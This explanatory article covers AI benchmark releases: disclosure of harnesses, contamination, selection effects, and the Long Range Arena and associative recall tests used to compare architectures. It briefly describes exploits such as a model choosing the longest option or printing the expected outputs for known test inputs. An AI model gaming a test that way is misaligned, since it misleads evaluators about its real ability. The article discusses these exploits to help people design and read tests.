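# Releasing AI capability benchmarks: comparing architectures, contamination and gaming

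## What is released with a benchmark, and how a score can mislead

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a program that generates them, with a rule for scoring answers. Developers use benchmarks to choose between designs while they build a model, and later to support public claims about it. Scores also influence the direction of research. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The article recounts how, in 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat other algorithms by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and how that result started the field's shift to deep learning. This was a change in the field's preferred architecture, meaning the structure of a model's computation as distinct from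 its training data, size and training method.

Many developers publish the benchmarks they use, which lets outsiders run the same tests on other models and check the publisher's numbers. Publication also puts the questions on the public internet, where much of the next model's training data comes from, and gives every developer a target to tune for. How reliable a public score is as evidence of ability therefore depends a good deal on what the developer released.

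### The parts of a release

A benchmark release can contain the questions, the correct answers, a program that generates questions, the harness, and the outputs of tested models. The harness is the code that gives a model the tasks and any tools, then scores its output.

Publishing the questions alone lets outsiders judge whether they require the ability the benchmark is named for, and lets developers search their training data for copies. Publishing the answers as well lets people score models and find mistakes in the answer key. The answers are also the riskiest part to publish, because a model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without working it out.

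The harness lets another laboratory run the same procedure on a different model and check the procedure for faults. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives an example from BenchCAD, a test in which models write code that reproduces industrial parts from pictures. Anthropic found that a typo in the benchmark's standard prompt had swapped the four camera positions, and that the grader rejected some geometrically correct shapes because of coding style. Both corrections are now in the benchmark's public code, but the faults would probably have stayed in everyone's scores if the harness had been private.

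Published outputs let readers check scores more closely without paying to run the models. For Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), researchers reran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on the major models of the day. They gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, used the same prompts for every model except Claude, and published all the raw prompts and predictions. Readers can use this record to find the questions on which two models differ, or to rescore the answers under another rule.

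Some developers publish only part of the test. Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built AutomationBench for internal use, to decide which models to deploy, and then released it, according to *Introducing AutomationBench*. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent (a model that acts in steps through tools) has to work across a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging platform while following a policy document. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, a module in an outside testing toolkit, runs the 600 public tasks with Zapier's scoring code. Zapier keeps further tasks private, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. These form a hidden test set, which the publisher withholds and uses to check results on the public tasks. Outsiders can study the method on the public tasks, and a model trained on those tasks cannot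 pass the private ones by repeating memorized answers. However, everyone has to trust Zapier for the private scores.

A fixed question set and a generator fail in different ways. Laboratories that run a fixed set a year apart use identical items, so their scores are easy to compare, but an item loses its value once a model has trained on it. A generator makes new items from random numbers. HashHop, for instance, produces chains of random character strings for a model to follow through a long text. Memorised answers don't help with new items, and the tester can produce as many items as precision requires or make them harder by changing a setting. But the generator is limited to questions that a program can mark, so the tasks tend to be artificial. A developer can also generate a million practice items and train a model on those. No test question would then appear in the training data, but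 the model would still have an advantage over competitors that hadn't practised the format.

### One exam, three scoring programs

In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant pointed out that Meta had mentioned custom prompts but not disclosed them. Another reran MMLU with Stanford's harness, HELM, and got a score close to Meta's.

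Hugging Face then ran several models through three public programs for testing models on MMLU: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and a harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the programs differed. All three gave the model five solved examples first, and their prompts were nearly the same, except that EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

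The scoring rules differed more. The original code takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, even if some other word is more probable. HELM gives credit only if the model produces the right letter. At that time, EleutherAI's program computed the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and took the most probable answer.

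| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B's score fell by about 15 points when the scoring program changed. Adding a constant to every score would not correct for the change, because the models' scores moved by different amounts and some rose. Falcon-40B scored below both LLaMA models under the first two programs and above both under the third. The two weakest models in the table scored about a third under EleutherAI's program, but close to the 25% expected from guessing under the others. A likely reason is that a weak model has not learned to match letters to options but can still assign a higher probability to the text of a true answer than to the text of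 a false one.

The three programs measure slightly different things and report the results under the same name, though none contains an obvious error. Hugging Face could trace the discrepancy because all three were public. It began rerunning its leaderboard after volunteers changed EleutherAI's code to match the original.

### Agent scores without their settings

An agent's harness determines which tools the model has, what stays in its context as the work grows, how many steps it may take and what happens after an error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models, all in the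 standard harness, scored within 4.9 points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. This comparison is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it sets one model in two harnesses, one of them built by the model's own maker, against a field of six. Their practical demand requires much less evidence. If changing the harness can move a score by 9.5 points, a table of agent scores should name the harness, and a comparison of models should either hold it fixed or vary it deliberately. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, now varies the harness deliberately, and measured *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

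Common practice falls short of this. In September 2026 Meta released its model Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives AutomationBench scores of 49.6% for that model, 50.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares these with the scores Anthropic published in the same week, which were 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's page states how much reasoning effort each model used, but not the tools, the step limit, the scoring rule or the set of tasks. Marie reports that, according to a separate methodology document, rival scores came from Meta's own runs, official leaderboards or the rivals' disclosures.

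AutomationBench can be run and scored in several ways. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* says the official ranking gives an agent two general tools and up to 50 steps, and counts a task only if every part of the final result is correct. The same package also offers modes with Zapier's own tools, and EvalScope's version reports partial credit, the fraction of checks that an agent satisfied, alongside the pass rate. The benchmark also has both public and private tasks. Any of these differences could account for some of the 23 points between the two scores for Opus 5, but the published tables do not show which did. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's.

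The public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve, is an example of better disclosure. According to Epoch AI's summary of the rules, every model runs through the full set four times in the same harness, timeouts count as failures, and provider outages are excluded. But outsiders still can't check a score if they don't have access to the model. Meta's launch score of 75.4% on DeepSWE came from a reasoning setting that, as TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reported, Meta was still holding back for safety testing, so outsiders could download the benchmark but couldn't run it on the model in that setting.

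### What architectures do differently with a long text

Benchmarks that guide the choice of architecture mostly test how a model handles what it has already read. Most large language models are transformers, in which each attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token *t*, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

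output*ₜ* = Σ*ᵢ≤ₜ* *wₜᵢ* *vᵢ*, with *wₜᵢ* proportional to exp(*qₜ* · *kᵢ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each key. This is full attention, in which every earlier token stays available in its original form. The 100,000th token requires 100,000 comparisons, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. The model must also hold all earlier keys and values in memory, called the key-value cache. In a model with 32 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and value, and 2 bytes per number, each token occupies 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A context of a million tokens therefore fills about 131 gigabytes.

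A fixed-state model avoids this by compressing everything it has read into a memory of constant size. Recurrent networks and state-space models belong to this family, and so does linear attention, which in its simplest form keeps one table of numbers *S* and adds to it at each token:

*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ, with output *Sₜqₜ*

With the dimensions above, each table holds 128 × 128 numbers, as many as the key-value cache holds for 64 tokens, and the table stays the same size even after a million tokens.

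The weakness shows up in associative recall, which means returning the value paired with a given key earlier in the context. After "Anna 4, Boris 7, Clara 2", the prompt "Boris" should produce 7. Full attention can do this by matching the query to the right key. In linear attention, the output is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query. If the keys are all at right angles, every term except the right one is zero and recall is exact. But a 128-dimensional space allows only 128 such keys, and with more pairs than that, the output starts to mix in values from other pairs. Rules that overwrite stale entries use the space better, though no memory of constant size can hold an unlimited number of arbitrary pairs.

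Hybrid models, the usual compromise, mix full-attention layers with layers that need less memory and computation, such as linear attention or sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the last few hundred or thousand tokens. If one layer in four uses full attention and the rest are linear, the key-value cache shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Whether the remaining full-attention layers are enough for recall has to be measured, and the result depends on the test. An exam of short questions such as MMLU requires little recall from context, so a hybrid can match a transformer there and still do worse at finding one of thousands of pairs in a long document. A laboratory that runs only the exam will conclude that the hybrid saves memory and computation with no loss of ability.

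Such an experiment can compare architectures only if everything else is equal. Suppose a hybrid beats last year's transformer by three points, but the team trained it on newer and cleaner data. The data may account for the whole gain. A difference in model size can mislead in the same way. Tuning is harder to equalise, because a learning rate that suits one design may work badly for another, and a team will tend to try many settings for its new idea but run the old baseline once. The solution is an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Large models are too expensive to train in matched pairs very often, so laboratories run ablations on small ones and rely on a proxy metric, an inexpensive test meant to predict how a large model will perform. The ranking may change at the larger scale. Outsiders can't avoid the problem by running a released benchmark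 on finished commercial models, because these differ in data, size and training.

### Three ways to a higher score without the ability

The first is contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close rewordings of them reach a model in training or during the test. This can happen unintentionally, as when a web crawl picks up the benchmark's files or a forum where people discuss the solutions. An agent with a search tool can also find the answers during the test. So when Anthropic ran a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model had retrieved them from such sources.

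Benchmark authors try to limit contamination by placing a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the benchmark's files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. The string can also help detect contamination, because a model that can complete it has very likely trained on some document that contained it. But it gives no protection if someone copies a question into a blog post or translates it without including the string, or if a developer doesn't filter for it.

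A developer can overfit to a benchmark even if its test data never leaked. Overfitting means making choices of data, training or design that raise the score on one test more than the ability it is meant to measure, often by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Critics said the Open LLM Leaderboard encouraged this. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* quotes analysts at SemiAnalysis, who held that the ranking led open-source developers to produce models of no practical use. It rejects the charge as exaggerated but concedes some truth in it. When Hugging Face later moved to harder tests, some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. These changes could have occurred because developers had tuned to the old tests or because the new tests measured different abilities, so they cannot settle the dispute.

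An exploit is a way to score points without the ability being tested. If the correct option in a multiple-choice exam is usually the longest, a model can do well by choosing the longest. If a coding test checks a program on three known inputs, a program that prints the three expected outputs will pass. Fresh questions help against memorised answers and lucky selection, but an exploit still works if the new questions share the old flaw. Finding an exploit requires reading the grading code and the model's answers, which is another reason to publish both.

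Selection is the easiest of the three to underestimate, because every step of it looks like ordinary good practice. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 variants of a model and tests each on the same 500 questions. Suppose also that the variants are equally good: over the whole range of questions that the benchmark could have contained, each would answer 70% correctly. The score of any one variant on 500 questions then has a standard error of

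√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring variant will therefore score about 73.8%, nearly 4 points above its true accuracy. With 100 variants, the excess is about 5 points. With 20 variants and 5,000 questions, it falls to 1.2 points.

In practice the errors are correlated, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between any two variants' errors is *r*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), which reduces it to 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 points at 0.9. Variants also differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are again independent, roughly half of the winner's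 lead over the average variant is due to luck.

The same arithmetic applies to any choice someone makes by looking at the score, such as the learning rate, the proportion of full-attention layers, the wording of a prompt or the settings of a harness. Marie notes that a newly launched model's score may follow a substantial search over configurations, while its rivals' scores are older or come from third parties. Three of the DeepSWE scores in the September 2026 launch announcements were 73.7%, 74.1% and 75.4%. On 113 tasks, the gap between the lowest and highest is about two tasks.

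Rerunning the test does not reveal the problem. An outsider who tests the winning variant on the same 500 questions will get about 73.8% again, because that variant was lucky in which questions the benchmark contains. On 500 new questions, its expected score is 70%. A hidden test set supplies new questions, but only while few people consult it. A laboratory that submits all 20 variants to the hidden set and reports the best result inflates its score by the same 3.8 points, so organisers of hidden tests limit the number of submissions.

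## Long Range Arena: a public contest between sequence architectures

By 2020 researchers had proposed many more efficient replacements for full attention, usually reporting quality close to the standard transformer's. These results were hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks, and some had pretrained their models on large text collections. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) provided a common set of tasks and rules. The team, from Google Research and DeepMind, published the tasks, the scoring code and its own implementations of eleven models: the standard transformer, a baseline in which tokens attend only to nearby tokens, and nine more efficient variants.

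### Six tasks and a table to copy

In all six tasks, the model classifies a sequence into one of two or ten classes. The sequences are long mainly because the designers split the inputs into small units, so the model receives a film review as individual characters and an image as a single row of pixels.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Length | Guessing | Transformer, 2020 | Best variant, 2020 |
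|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | The result of nested operations such as MAX and MEDIAN on digits | 2,000 | 10% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Text | Whether a film review is positive | up to 4,000 | 50% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Retrieval | Whether one of two papers cites the other | 2 × 4,000 | 50% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Image | Which of ten kinds of object a small grey picture shows | 1,024 | 10% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
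| Pathfinder | Whether a dashed line connects two dots | 1,024 | 50% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Path-X | The same, in a picture of 128 × 128 pixels | 16,384 | 50% | fail | fail |

Every model started from random weights and learned only from the task's labelled examples. Tay and colleagues ruled out pretraining partly so that researchers without industrial computing resources could take part, and partly because they thought pretraining obscured what the architecture itself contributed. Anyone with a new model could copy the 2020 results into their own paper if they kept the model size the same, did not pretrain, and did not change the basic setup, for instance by feeding in words instead of characters.

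The first scores were close. Averaged over the five tasks that at least one model could do, the transformer scored 54.4% and the best variant, BigBird, scored 55.0%. The other eight variants scored between 50.6% and 53.5%. Training speed and memory use differed much more. On 4,000-character reviews, a variant called Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the transformer and used about a ninth of the memory, while its average score across the five tasks was three points lower. These results were useful because the main question in 2020 was how much accuracy the more efficient variants gave up.

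The scores were also low, and some results in the paper suggest why. On the film reviews, models without pretraining scored in the high 80s when reading whole words but only in the mid 60s when reading characters. On the image task, adding a small convolution (a filter that combines neighbouring pixels) before the transformer raised its score from 42% to 75%. Neither change helps a model connect distant parts of a sequence. Tay and colleagues excluded such changes because they did not fit the purpose of the task, and cautioned that more aggressive tuning could change the ranking.

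### S4 and the Path-X task

A year later Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, tested a fixed-state model called S4 on the suite. At step *k*, S4 multiplies its memory *x* by a matrix *A*, adds the new input *u*, and reads off an output *y*:

*xₖ* = *Axₖ₋₁* + *Buₖ*, with *yₖ* = *Cxₖ*

Substituting each step into the next gives

*yₖ* = Σ*ᵢ* (*CAⁱB*) *uₖ₋ᵢ*

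Each output is therefore a weighted sum of all inputs so far. The weight on an input depends only on how many steps back it lies, whereas attention weights depend on what the tokens contain. The weighted sum is a convolution as long as the whole sequence, so a graphics processor can compute it for all positions at once. But the weights involve high powers of *A*, which tend to vanish or explode. Gu and colleagues started training from the HiPPO matrix, which lets the memory keep a compressed history of the input, and they found a fast and stable way to compute the weights.

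S4 averaged 80.5% over all six tasks. The 2020 transformer averaged 53.7%, counting its failure on Path-X as 50%, and the best model published in between averaged 59.4%. S4's 88% on Path-X attracted particular attention. Every earlier model had done no better than chance there, including those that scored above 70% on the smaller version of the same puzzle, so S4 appeared to have a new capability. Gu and colleagues later revised S4's figures to 86.1% overall and 96.4% on Path-X.

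Three details in the same paper should have made readers careful about the size of the gap. First, the revision added 5.6 points to S4's average through what the paper calls minor changes to training settings. On the same six-task basis, only 3.7 points had separated the best and worst of the transformer and its nine variants in 2020, and nobody had retuned those. Second, the model sizes differed. On the image task S4 had six layers of 512 features and the transformer had three layers of 64, though S4 was the smaller model on two other tasks. Third, the transformer trailed S4 by more than 30 points on the suite but was slightly ahead in ordinary language modelling, the task for which most people were training transformers. With about 250 million parameters each, the transformer had a perplexity of 20.5 and S4 had 21.0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower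 is better.

The suite still became the standard test for S4's successors. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) reported an average of 87.4% and a Path-X score of 98.5% in the abstract of *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. Some other teams simplified S4's mathematics and took an unchanged score as evidence that they had lost nothing important, while others added parts of S4 to different designs. MEGA, which combines attention with a moving average over the sequence, reached 88.2%. One group looked for what these models had in common and concluded that a long convolution did well if it had few parameters for its length and gave distant inputs less weight than near ones, which is strange for a model that is supposed to excel at distant connections.

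### The pretraining re-test

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, dropped the rule against pretraining but added no data. They first trained the model to fill in hidden parts of each training sequence (half the pixels in a picture, 15% of the characters in a text), then trained it on the labels as before. They call this self-pretraining. Their first experiment kept the transformer at its 2020 size, and their second used larger transformers with rotary embeddings, a now common way of encoding position that makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens.

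| Model | Training | Text | Image | Path-X | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 size | labels only | 64.3% | 42.4% | chance | 53.7% |
| Transformer, 2020 size | self-pretrained | 89.3% | 74.2% | 87.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger rotary transformer | labels only | 79.1% | 75.0% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Larger rotary transformer | self-pretrained | 91.0% | 86.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% |
| S4 | labels only | 86.8% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 86.1% |
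| S4 | self-pretrained | 90.3% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 86.8% |

The original gap between the transformer and S4 was 32.4 points. It shrinks to about half a point when both models are self-pretrained and the transformer is larger. Pretraining's share of the improvement depends on the order of the changes. Pretraining the small transformer adds 27.7 points, and enlarging it then adds 4.9. If the enlargement and rotary embeddings come first, they add 20.6 points and pretraining adds 11.9. The paper's title therefore overstates the case a little, because nearly two thirds of the gap closes without any pretraining. A larger transformer trained only on labels can even solve Path-X, a task supposedly out of reach for attention.

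Pretraining also takes extra computation, which could have explained the gain. To check, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and used a fifth of them for pretraining the models to fill in gaps. The transformer's accuracy still rose from 75.0% to 84.5% on images and from 79.1% to 90.2% on reviews, while S4 lost less than a point on images and gained two on reviews.

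A likely explanation is that the labels carry little information. The review task has 25,000 training examples, and each provides a single yes or no about a couple of thousand characters or more. From this a transformer has to learn both how letters form words and which words matter. Pretraining it to guess 15% of the characters in a 2,000-character review would give it about 300 predictions to learn from in the same text. S4 needs this pretraining less because its design already ties the weight of an input to its distance. The 2020 protocol gave every model the same amount of pretraining, as a good ablation should, but that amount was zero, where the two designs differ most in how much they can learn. Researchers mistook its evidence about learning from few labels for evidence about the ability to use long sequences.

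The re-test also weakened the case for some of S4's components. On four of the tasks, replacing the HiPPO starting values with random ones lowered S4's score by 8.5 points when it learned from labels only, but by 1.7 points after self-pretraining. A much simpler recurrent model came within about a point of S4 when both were self-pretrained. A team that used the original protocol to decide which components to keep would have highly valued some that pretraining makes nearly redundant.

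S4 kept some of its advantages after self-pretraining. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, self-pretraining raised S4 from 67.8% to 87.1%, while the transformer needed too much compute to run. On raw recordings of spoken words, when the models could use only earlier sound, S4 led by 9 points both before and after self-pretraining. The finding that transformers match S4 therefore holds for the average on this suite but not for every long signal. The work won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, as Amos, Berant and Gupta note in a later summary.

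### How far back a model has to look

Tay and colleagues had offered evidence that their tasks required wide attention. They took the best transformer for each task and found that the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to was large. But a model may attend to more distant tokens than it needs to, and the model used for the reviews was right only 64% of the time. Tay and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a better model might manage with shorter distances.

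A more direct test is to limit how far information can travel within a model and measure how its score changes. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) did this with stacks of small convolutions in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*. In each layer, a position receives information only from a few neighbours on either side, so information can travel at most that distance times the number of layers.

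| Task | Furthest reach on either side | Score | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 characters | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Retrieval | 8 characters | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| ListOps | 90 symbols | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| Image | 180 pixels | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| Pathfinder | 180 pixels | 72.3% | 96.0% |

Eight characters on either side are enough to recognise a word like "dreadful", and a model that combines such words across a whole review will usually classify it correctly as positive or negative. With a slightly wider filter, the small convolutions matched MEGA on the reviews. The two text tasks therefore provide almost no evidence about long-range ability. On Pathfinder, however, the model was 24 points behind MEGA even with a reach of 180 pixels, between five and six rows of the picture. With filters half as wide, its accuracy was close to chance.

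Miralles-González and colleagues also trained a transformer to 85.7% on these five tasks without a separate pretraining phase, compared with MEGA's 86.3%. They varied the training images, shuffled the numbers in ListOps where this leaves the answer unchanged, added easier Pathfinder examples, and had the model fill in missing characters while it learned to classify. Without these measures, the same rotary transformer scored 65.0%. A larger rotary transformer that Amos and colleagues trained only on labels averaged 72.2% on the same tasks, a difference of 7 points even though both groups were trying to test the transformer fairly.

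Position encoding also affected the score. Under the improved training, the model scored 69.5% with learned position embeddings, 16 points below the rotary version. This is consistent with *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024), which improved transformers on the suite by building a preference for smoothness and for nearby tokens into attention. It is odd that a preference for nearby tokens helps on a test of long-range ability, unless much of the test is local.

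However, Miralles-González and colleagues could not test their criticism on Path-X, the longest task and the one that made S4 well known, because they lacked the computing resources. They consider Pathfinder and similar synthetic puzzles the soundest part of the suite because the designer can control the distance between the relevant pieces, and they call for a redesign based on such puzzles.

### What publication did

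The release made a new comparison possible and attracted outside entries. Tay and colleagues kept a public leaderboard, on which a submission called TLB reached 66.5% over five tasks. But teams were allowed to copy the 2020 table, which spread its flaw along with its data. They could tune a new model and leave the transformer baseline as it stood in 2020. Copying took no extra work and following the rules looked rigorous, while improving the baseline would only have made a team's own model look worse by comparison.

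The same openness let others find the problem. Amos and colleagues built on the public S4 code and followed the published model configurations closely, so they could attribute most of the difference to training. Miralles-González and colleagues could run their experiments on single consumer graphics cards because the designers had insisted on small tasks. Still, almost three years passed between the release and the re-test, and in that time researchers developed a family of architectures around the scores.

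Corrections to the 2020 results have spread more slowly than the results themselves. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) compares a new architecture with the 2020 transformer score of 54.4%, sixteen months after Amos and colleagues got a transformer of that size to about 80% on the same five tasks. *W4S4* (2025), which proposes a variant of S4, cites the suite and Path-X as evidence of S4's strength. It is unclear how common such uses of the benchmark still are in 2026.

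Other researchers have turned to tests in which a model must retrieve a specific item from a long text. *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (Huang, 2024) compared a transformer, a state-space model called Mamba2 and a hybrid of the two, each with 2.7 billion parameters and the same training data. On a set of such tasks at 2,000 tokens, the transformer scored 36.7%, Mamba2 32.9% and the hybrid 30.4%. At 4,000 tokens, which exceeded its training length, the transformer fell to 0.3%, while the other two scored about 13%.

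## Associative recall tests: small tasks that guide architecture design

Long Range Arena compared existing architectures, but designers also use tests while they are still developing a new layer. They write a program that generates strings of random tokens containing a puzzle, train a two-layer model on these strings, often for only a few minutes, and check whether it can learn the puzzle. If it can't, they change the layer and try again. Many of these puzzles test associative recall because fixed-state models are weakest at it.

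### The puzzles behind H3 and Mamba

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues trained small models on two tasks to find out why state-space models such as S4 trailed transformers in language modelling. In the induction head task, a special marker appears inside a 30-token string and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall task, a 20-token string lists pairs of letters and digits and ends with one of the letters, and the model must produce the digit paired with that letter.

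| Model | Score on induction head | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% |

S4D is a simplified S4, and Gated State Spaces is a state-space model that its designers built for language. Fu and colleagues concluded from their failures that such models lacked two abilities: remembering a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

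output = *Q* ⊙ diag(shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If the string contains the pair "a 3", the shift memory, which holds the last few tokens, still holds "a" when 3 arrives. The inner multiplication passes 3 to the diagonal memory because the token before it was "a". The diagonal memory keeps 3 for the rest of the string, and the outer multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again.

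The improvement carried over to real text. On a collection of web pages, with about 125 million parameters each, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. But when Fu and colleagues tested versions with two attention layers, H3 scored 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8. H3's lead fell from 3 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers gave Gated State Spaces the recall it lacked. The puzzles had correctly identified a missing ability, but designers willing to use a little attention gained little from the new layer.

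A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) started from a different task, selective copying, in which the gaps between the tokens are random. S4's fixed weighting by distance is enough for plain copying, where every token has to reappear after the same delay, but no fixed delay works when the gaps vary. A model with S4 layers scored 18.3% on selective copying, and putting the same layer into the H3 design raised this only to 57.0%.

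Gu and Dao's remedy was to let each input control what happens to the memory. In the simplest case, the rule is

*gₜ* = σ(*w* · *xₜ* + *b*), with *hₜ* = (1 − *gₜ*) *hₜ₋₁* + *gₜ* *xₜ*

Here *x* is the input, *h* is the memory, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When *g* is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory, and when *g* is close to 1, it overwrites the memory with the token. Replacing the S4 layer with this selective version, and changing nothing else, raised the score from 18.3% to 97.0%. The full Mamba design reached 99.8%. The selective version can't be computed as a convolution, so Gu and Dao had to write new code to make it fast on graphics processors.

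Mamba was also trained on an induction head task with 256-token strings and tested on strings of up to 1,048,576 tokens. It made no errors, while no other model succeeded beyond twice the training length. (Attention models ran out of memory beyond 16,384 tokens.) But the task only requires the model to carry one token, from a vocabulary of 16, across that distance. The result therefore shows that Mamba can ignore a million irrelevant tokens, but it is little evidence of how much Mamba can remember. The company Magic criticised the induction-head tests when it released HashHop.

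### Multi-query associative recall

By 2023, several attention-free models solved the recall puzzles perfectly but still trailed transformers on real text. To explain this gap, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data and looked at which tokens the transformers predicted better. They compared the transformers mainly with gated convolutions such as Hyena, which combine S4-style long convolutions with multiplication by the input.

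Arora and colleagues counted a token as a test of recall if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same text, and if that pair was rare in the training data (at most 1,250 occurrences). If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, the next "Rice" after "Tim" counts. The "the" in "of the" does not, because a model can learn that pair in training. Only 6.4% of tokens met both conditions, but on average they accounted for 82% of the gap between the gated convolutions and the transformers. The calculation for each model is

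share of gap = (fraction of tokens that test recall) × (gap in log perplexity on those tokens) / (gap in log perplexity on all tokens)

For an H3 model and a transformer with about 360 million parameters each, this gives 0.064 × (1.57 − 0.69) / (2.34 − 2.25), or about 63%. Arora and colleagues, working from unrounded figures, report 66%. The share was about 40% for a long convolution without gating and 100% for the smaller Hyena model, which was slightly better than the transformer on all the other tokens.

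A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43, although it was 20 times as large and was trained on five times as much text. Tuning is unlikely to explain such a large difference, though the difference applies only to this small class of tokens.

The older puzzles had missed the problem because they were too easy in particular ways. They asked one question per string, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text calls for several recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore released a harder version with their code, called multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. It uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. A very small item looks like this:

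D 7 K 2 M 9 K ? D ? M ?

The correct answers are 2, 7 and 9, which lie three tokens before the second K, seven before the second D and five before the second M. A convolution's weight for each distance is fixed whatever the tokens are, so a filter that picks out the right token for K picks out a wrong one for D. A convolutional model can only get around this by covering many distances at once, which takes more width as the strings get longer. A two-layer transformer can solve the item at any distance. Its first layer attaches to each token a copy of the token before it, so the 2 is labeled with K. In the second layer, the second K matches that label and retrieves the 2.

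Linear attention has a different problem with the same item: the stored pairs interfere with one another. If each key overlaps with the others by 0.1, the query K returns 2 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, which is closer to 4 than to the correct value, 2. Real models store the values as lists of numbers, but the mixing works the same way. Training can easily keep three keys from overlapping, but the version of the test in *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) has up to 1,024 pairs in a string of 4,096 tokens.

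Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on strings of 64 to 512 tokens. The transformer solved the task at every length with a width of 64, meaning 64 numbers represented each token. The gated convolutions got above 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the string's length.

### From the finding to a design

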